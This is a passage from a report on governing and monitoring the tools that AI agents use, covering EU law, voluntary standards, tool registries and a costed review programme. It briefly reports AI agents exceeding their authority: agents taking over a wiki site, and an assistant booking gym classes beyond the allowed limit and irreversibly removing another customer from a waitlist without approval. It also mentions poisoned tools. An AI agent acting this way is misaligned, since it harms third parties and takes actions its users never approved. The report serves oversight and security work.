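The published record of incidents is also incomplete. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Some employees said they had known for weeks. A company that keeps no logs may have nothing to disclose, so a short list of incidents can mean either that its agents behave well or that nobody is monitoring them.

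In a more everyday case, an AI assistant booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed, according to a news report described by Australia's cybersecurity agency in August 2026 (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved those steps. A reviewer who tested the booking system with a dummy account might have found that it let one customer change another's place, which is a flaw in the gym's software as much as in the assistant.

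After the incidents, both Anthropic and the UK institute restricted the internet access that the agents had used. The institute no longer allows it by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic has switched it off for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A company whose agents need the web for their daily work can't switch it off, but it could let them read pages freely and require approval before they send anything.

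## What laws, standards and proposals ask of ongoing monitoring

Anthropic and the UK institute chose their own restrictions after something went wrong. Other organisations are also largely free to choose their own, because the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems that change after approval do not apply yet. Most other guidance is voluntary, and little of it directly addresses an agent's tools.

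### What the EU AI Act will require, and when

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties cover only "high-risk" systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. These include safety components of some products, and systems for certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants. The example firm's invoice-paying agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that screened the firm's job applicants would be.

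General-purpose assistants are harder to classify by risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover only how to decide whether a system is high-risk. Guidance on the duties for high-risk systems is due later.

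An amendment published in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help to identify a major change to the system. Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use such a system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027. The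 first duties apply three months after that deadline.

These articles don't mention tool definitions, hashes or endpoints, so a provider could keep extensive logs that still don't show which version of a tool an agent used. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident, by which time a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the log contains the data the controls are meant to protect, so keeping everything for years isn't a good answer either.

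Two authorities may each see only part of a case. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. National authorities still supervise outside companies that use those systems. If the example firm connected a harmful tool to such an agent, the AI Office would supervise the agent's maker and a national authority would supervise the firm.

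### Whether a new tool counts as a "substantial modification"

A provider has to assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

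*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the consequence as a new assessment and a wait for a new certificate. This is an overstatement for many systems, since providers can assess most of the listed uses themselves. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, providers also need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

A new tool sometimes counts as a substantial modification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent has not changed when it picks tools from a documented catalogue, provided that this behaviour was foreseen, tested and covered in the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists added external tools among the changes that may alter a system's risks. *Update Opacity* (2026) includes changed connections to outside software among the changes that may lead to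 a new assessment.

Suppose the hiring agent's first assessment covered three job boards and a calendar. Switching from one of those job boards to another would be fine. Adding a tool that analyses video interviews would probably be a substantial modification, because it introduces a new kind of data and new ways to treat applicants unfairly. Whether adding a fourth job board would be one depends on how the provider worded the assessment.

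CERRE notes that the scope of the first assessment determines who carries the burden of later ones. Providers therefore have a reason to define that scope broadly. An assessment that covered "any job board" could avoid many repeats, but it would also cover tools that nobody had examined. A better assessment would set conditions for new tools. For example, it could require that a new job board only return listings and not receive applicants' data. The firm could then check each new tool against those conditions.

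The test works less well when a tool changes but the agent does not. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The second system's alarms may now be wrong, even though that system has not changed and the update may not count as a substantial modification of either system. The same could happen to an agent that relies on a vendor's tool.

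General assistants raise a different problem because they usually have no initial assessment to compare a change with. An AI office assistant might gain access to the personnel system and start comparing job candidates, even though no one decided to use it for hiring. CERRE asks for guidance on who would be responsible.

### How much re-assessment is reasonable

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that providers, at a minimum, save regular snapshots of the tool catalogue, the agent's memory and its rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline, and have a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. A firm that requests its tool lists every hour already has the catalogue snapshots. The paper also claims that providers cannot currently sell high-risk agents in the EU if changes in the agents' behaviour are untraceable, but the requirements it relies on do not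 apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

CERRE warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. At the 11.9% monthly rate of change in registry records, about 24 of the example firm's 200 servers would change each month. If each change required a new assessment of the agents involved, the firm would do almost 290 assessments a year, many of them for spelling corrections or new version numbers.

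But a series of small changes can add up to a different system. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether past minor changes together amount to a substantial modification, and acknowledges that this would raise compliance costs. The think tank's series receives support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial modification", though CERRE says its research is independent. The periodic check is a sensible compromise for tools because software can quickly compare the current catalogue with a snapshot from the first assessment.

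### Who would know that a tool had changed

According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell its original provider about the change. A company that sells access to a general-purpose system over the internet may have no practical way to see what its customers connect to the system. Deployers have to report risks and serious incidents to the provider, but a new tool is not in itself a risk or a serious incident.

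Article 25 requires suppliers of tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Such an agreement could require ten days' notice before a supplier changes a tool's definition or moves its server. However, the article exempts suppliers who make their tools public under a free and open-source licence, as the developers of many MCP servers do. The provider would have to notice changes to those tools itself.

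The EU's data-protection law already covers agents that handle personal data, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that Spain's data-protection authority published guidance on this in February 2026. The organisation that deploys an agent and decides what it is for remains responsible for the data, even when the agent acts on its own. A firm could not simply blame the agent if a vendor's tool began sending customer records elsewhere.

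The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also applied to financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It requires them to manage risks from their technology suppliers, test their systems and report incidents. A company that sells agents to a bank may count as such a supplier. A bank would find it hard to justify having no list of its agents' tools, though DORA does not set a schedule for re-checking them.

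### Voluntary guidance from NIST, Singapore and OWASP

In 2011 NIST, the US standards agency, published a guide to continuous monitoring for federal agencies (Special Publication 800-137). In the guide, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk. The guide advises organisations to check a control more often if it changes frequently or if its failure would do serious harm. This approach suits agent tools well, because an organisation can check a payment tool daily and a weather tool only occasionally.

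NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 asks organisations to regularly monitor risks from outside resources, which would include a vendor's tools. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and identity. Private companies can choose whether to follow any of this.

Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit agents' tools and permissions, test agents before use and keep monitoring them afterwards. The organisation decides how often to review a tool again.

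OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has one list for agents and another for MCP. The agent list includes weaknesses in the supply chain of tools and other components. The MCP list includes poisoned tools, unapproved servers, and missing audit records. A firm can use these lists to check whether its monitoring plan omits a type of risk, but they are not a standard that it can pass or fail.

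| Text | Binding on the example firm? | What it asks when tools change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For high-risk uses, from December 2027 | A new assessment if the change is substantial |
| EU data-protection law | Yes, if it handles personal data covered by EU law | Continued responsibility for the data |
| DORA | Yes, if it is an EU financial company | Management of risks from suppliers |
| NIST guidance | No | More frequent checks where change or harm is greater |
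| Singapore's framework | No | Monitoring at intervals the firm chooses |
| OWASP lists | No | No set action, though they name the risks |
| AWS's advice | No | A security review before agents use a new version |

### One cloud provider's practice

*AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the most detailed instructions of these. Under this guidance, a company keeps a registry of approved tools and blocks all others. Each entry records the approved version, the permissions the tool needs, how sensitive its data is, and the dates of the last review and its expiry. Software automatically removes tools whose review has expired.

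For agents in programming software, the application downloads the list of approved servers when it starts and again at intervals, typically every 24 hours. It shuts down any local server that is no longer on the list. A server the company bans in the morning could therefore stay in use until the next day, so the company needs a faster way to block servers in an emergency.

AWS also warns that its gateway does not block tools by default. Once an administrator adds a server, any agent that can reach the gateway can use that server's tools unless the firm adds separate access rules. A firm could easily assume, wrongly, that adding servers to the gateway also restricts who can use their tools.

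AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* describes five levels of maturity. At the second, a company has a shared list of tools but relies on reviewers to enforce it. At the fourth, a policy outside the model checks every call and blocks any without explicit permission. At the fifth, software also looks for agents whose settings have drifted from the approved list.

That last check finds agents connected to unapproved servers, but if the operator of an approved remote server rewrote a tool's description, the check would miss it because the agent's settings would still match the list. Pinning a version has the same weakness for remote servers, since the operator can change the code without changing the version number. AWS asks for a stricter review of remote servers and limits on their network connections. These measures reduce the possible damage, but to detect the change, the firm would still need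 to compare the hashes of live tool definitions.

Expiry dates ensure that someone eventually reviews every tool again, but they don't solve this either, because most of the outdated judgments in Bharti's commercial scanner had not yet expired. AWS sells the products it recommends, although a firm could build similar controls with other software.

### Registries that record changes

Firms would have less of this work if registries recorded changes to tools. Kraishan proposes that the official MCP registry store each version of a server's tool definitions and publish the differences in machine-readable form. Under the proposal, users would also have to consent again if a server moved to a different host.

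The consent rule would add little work. Wang and colleagues found that six of 1,000 remote servers changed their listed address in a month, so the example firm would have to approve about one move a month. The request should go to someone who can investigate the new host, because many users would click "yes" without checking. The rule would not catch a stranger who bought an abandoned domain, because the host would stay the same.

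Storing tool definitions is harder. Servers may show different tools to customers with different permissions, so one server could need several records. An operator could also register one definition and send agents another, so the application would have to compare the two. A mismatch might be an attack or a late update to the registry.

Software package registries faced a similar problem, because a package's contents can change while its name stays the same. Kraishan says they responded with versions that nobody can alter after publication, signed records of where a package came from, and warnings about withdrawn releases. On npm, for example, publishers must give new code a new version number, so a user who has pinned version 1.0.15 keeps getting the same code.

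These measures don't protect users who update automatically, because a harmful release, such as postmark-mcp's, gets a new version number like any other. Version numbers also don't reliably show what has changed. Kraishan cites a study of Maven, a registry for Java packages, which found that releases broke existing connections regardless of what their version numbers indicated.

A registry could keep each version of a local MCP server, as npm does for packages, but for a remote server it could keep only the tool definitions, not the behaviour.

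### A public log of tool definitions

Sohail suggests a public log that operators can add to but nobody can delete from. Whenever an operator deployed a server, it would submit the server's tool definitions, and the log would produce a signed record. When an agent connected, the gateway would compare the hash of the server's definitions with the logged hash. Outsiders could then scan tool definitions even for servers that require a login. Sohail presents this as a design direction and has not tested it.

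The model for this is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. Google engineers developed it after an attacker obtained false certificates from the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, but they do not prevent one from being issued. In 2015 Google used them to find that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

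Certificate Transparency works partly because a few browser makers can enforce it. Chrome began to require logging for new certificates in 2018, so the companies that issued them had to take part. The makers of the largest AI assistants could likewise require logging for tool definitions, but this would probably cut off many small developers at first.

Website owners also have a strong reason to watch for false certificates in their own name. But a dangerous change to a tool may come from the tool's operator, so customers or security companies would have to watch for it. Few customers will read a log every day, so a shared service that sent each firm the changes to the servers it uses would be more realistic.

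Some companies would object to publishing the definitions of their private tools, because these can reveal how their systems work. They could publish only a hash of each definition, which would let customers confirm that they had received the registered text but would not let outsiders scan it. In either case, the log would not cover the code behind a definition. The log might be most useful after an incident, when an investigator could check what a server had registered on a particular day.

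### Government monitoring of public tools

Governments could also watch the whole market for signs of new risks. Stein built the census of public tools in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Financial authorities want early warning of agents that make payments, and the census showed the number of servers with such tools rising quickly. A regulator could use these counts to decide which companies to interview and what data to request.

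Stein recommends this kind of monitoring for early questions about how people use agents, followed by surveys, interviews and records of actual use. This is reasonable, because public tools are easy to count and an authority doesn't need anyone's permission to count them.

The method is much less useful for protecting a particular firm, because the firm can't tell from a count of payment servers that one server's code changed last night. Stein also suggests tracking published skills to learn more about what agents do with general-purpose tools, but this could miss instructions that agents write themselves.

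### A programme for 200 servers

Until registries offer more help, the example firm has to do most of the monitoring itself. It would start by blocking every tool not on its approved list. Reviewing all 1,780 of its tools for the first time would take one person about eleven months, but the firm could spread out the work by allowing only reviewed servers and adding the rest as it reviews them.

Next, the firm would sort the servers by the worst harm their tools could do. The top group might contain 40 servers whose tools move money, delete records, run commands or send data outside the firm. The firm should make this judgment itself, because a server's own annotations can be wrong. It should also consider which tools each agent can use in combination. A search tool is more dangerous in an agent that can also read customer records, since the agent could put private details into a search query.

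The firm's software would request every tool list hourly and compare the hashes. If a tool in the top group changed, it would stop working until someone approved the change. Other changed tools could keep working for a few days while the change waited in a queue, unless the change added a new tool or moved the server to another host.

Reviewers would then spend two hours on each of the 24 or so servers that change each month, or about 48 hours in total. A first review takes much longer, at an hour per tool, because here reviewers would read only the differences and repeat the relevant tests. The table adds the other work, assuming the firm connects five new servers a month.

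| Task | Amount of work | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Re-review after a change | 24 servers, two hours each | 48 |
| First review of new connections | 5 servers, an hour per tool | 45 |
| Yearly sweep of the top group | 40 servers, an hour per tool | 30 |
| Yearly sweep of the others | 160 servers, two hours each | 27 |
| Reading sampled traces | 300 agent runs, five minutes each | 25 |
| Total | | 175 |

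One full-time reviewer with a little help could do this. The estimate leaves out the engineers who maintain the gateway and the people who investigate incidents. Five new servers a month would add 60 a year, so the firm should remove servers that its agents no longer use.

A random sample of 300 traces is good for finding common problems but will probably miss rare ones. If one run in 10,000 did something harmful, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including such a run. The firm should therefore take most of the sample from runs that moved money, changed records or sent data out, and give extra attention to runs that used a browser or a command line.

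Finally, the firm should report how much its monitoring covered. It could state how many servers its reviewers have examined since those servers last changed, what share of last month's tool calls went to approved tools, and how many remote servers run code that nobody at the firm has seen. It should also say that it did not review every possible chain of tools. A customer or regulator would learn more from these figures than from a statement that the firm "audits its agents' tools". The firm can keep the names of unreviewed servers private to avoid helping attackers.

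### If tools change faster or anyone can add a server

The 48-hour estimate is based on the rate at which registry records change, and live tools may change more often. If they changed three times as often, the firm would have to re-review about 72 servers each month, which would take 144 hours. At five times the rate, it would have to re-review 120 servers, which would take 240 hours. The total workload would rise to about 270 hours a month in the first case and 370 in the second, so the firm would need two or three reviewers instead of one.

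Repeated changes could also add to the load, because the figure of 24 includes each server only once, however often it changes. With 1.465% of records changing on a typical day, 200 servers would produce about 88 changes a month, and reviewing each one separately would take 176 hours. The firm can avoid most of this work by reviewing several changes to a low-risk server together, but doing the same for a payment tool would leave the tool switched off for longer.

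The programme becomes unworkable if users may add any server they like. If the firm had 500 employees and each added a different server every month, first reviews alone would take 4,450 hours a month, the work of about 28 people. If their choices overlapped and they added only 100 different servers a month, the firm would still need five or six reviewers, and more each month as the list grew.

A firm that wants to allow this cannot rely on review. It could instead let employees connect any server to an agent that has no access to private data and cannot change anything in the firm's systems. A bad tool could still give wrong answers, but it would have little to steal or damage.

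### What strict rules cost

Strict rules also inconvenience the people who use the agents. If each of the 24 changed servers stopped working for one day, the firm would lose about 0.6% of its servers' working days in a month. Even this small loss could disrupt work, because it would fall mostly on servers that update often, which may be the ones employees use most. New tools would also arrive later, and a small team with an urgent job may not want to wait a week for a reviewer.

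Pinning can also make a firm less safe, because it delays security fixes as well as harmful updates. Reviewers should therefore handle urgent fixes first, and the firm needs someone who can approve them at short notice.

Employees may also bypass rules they find too slow. MoonPay's staff had connected approved assistants directly to internal systems before the company installed its gateway. Someone who cannot get a calendar tool approved might tell an agent to open the calendar in a browser, which gives the agent more freedom and leaves a worse record. A firm could therefore gain control by loosening a strict rule slightly, if that gets employees to follow it.

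Rules are best loosened where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. AWS describes a company that switches MCP off by default but gives certain teams their own approved list. The example firm could approve low-risk tools after an automatic check and have a person review them later. It could reserve the full process for tools that spend money, delete records or send private data, and require a person to approve the largest payments, as Stein suggests for consequential actions. Even a low-risk tool receives whatever the agent sends it, so the firm should allow the quicker approval only for agents that work with public data.
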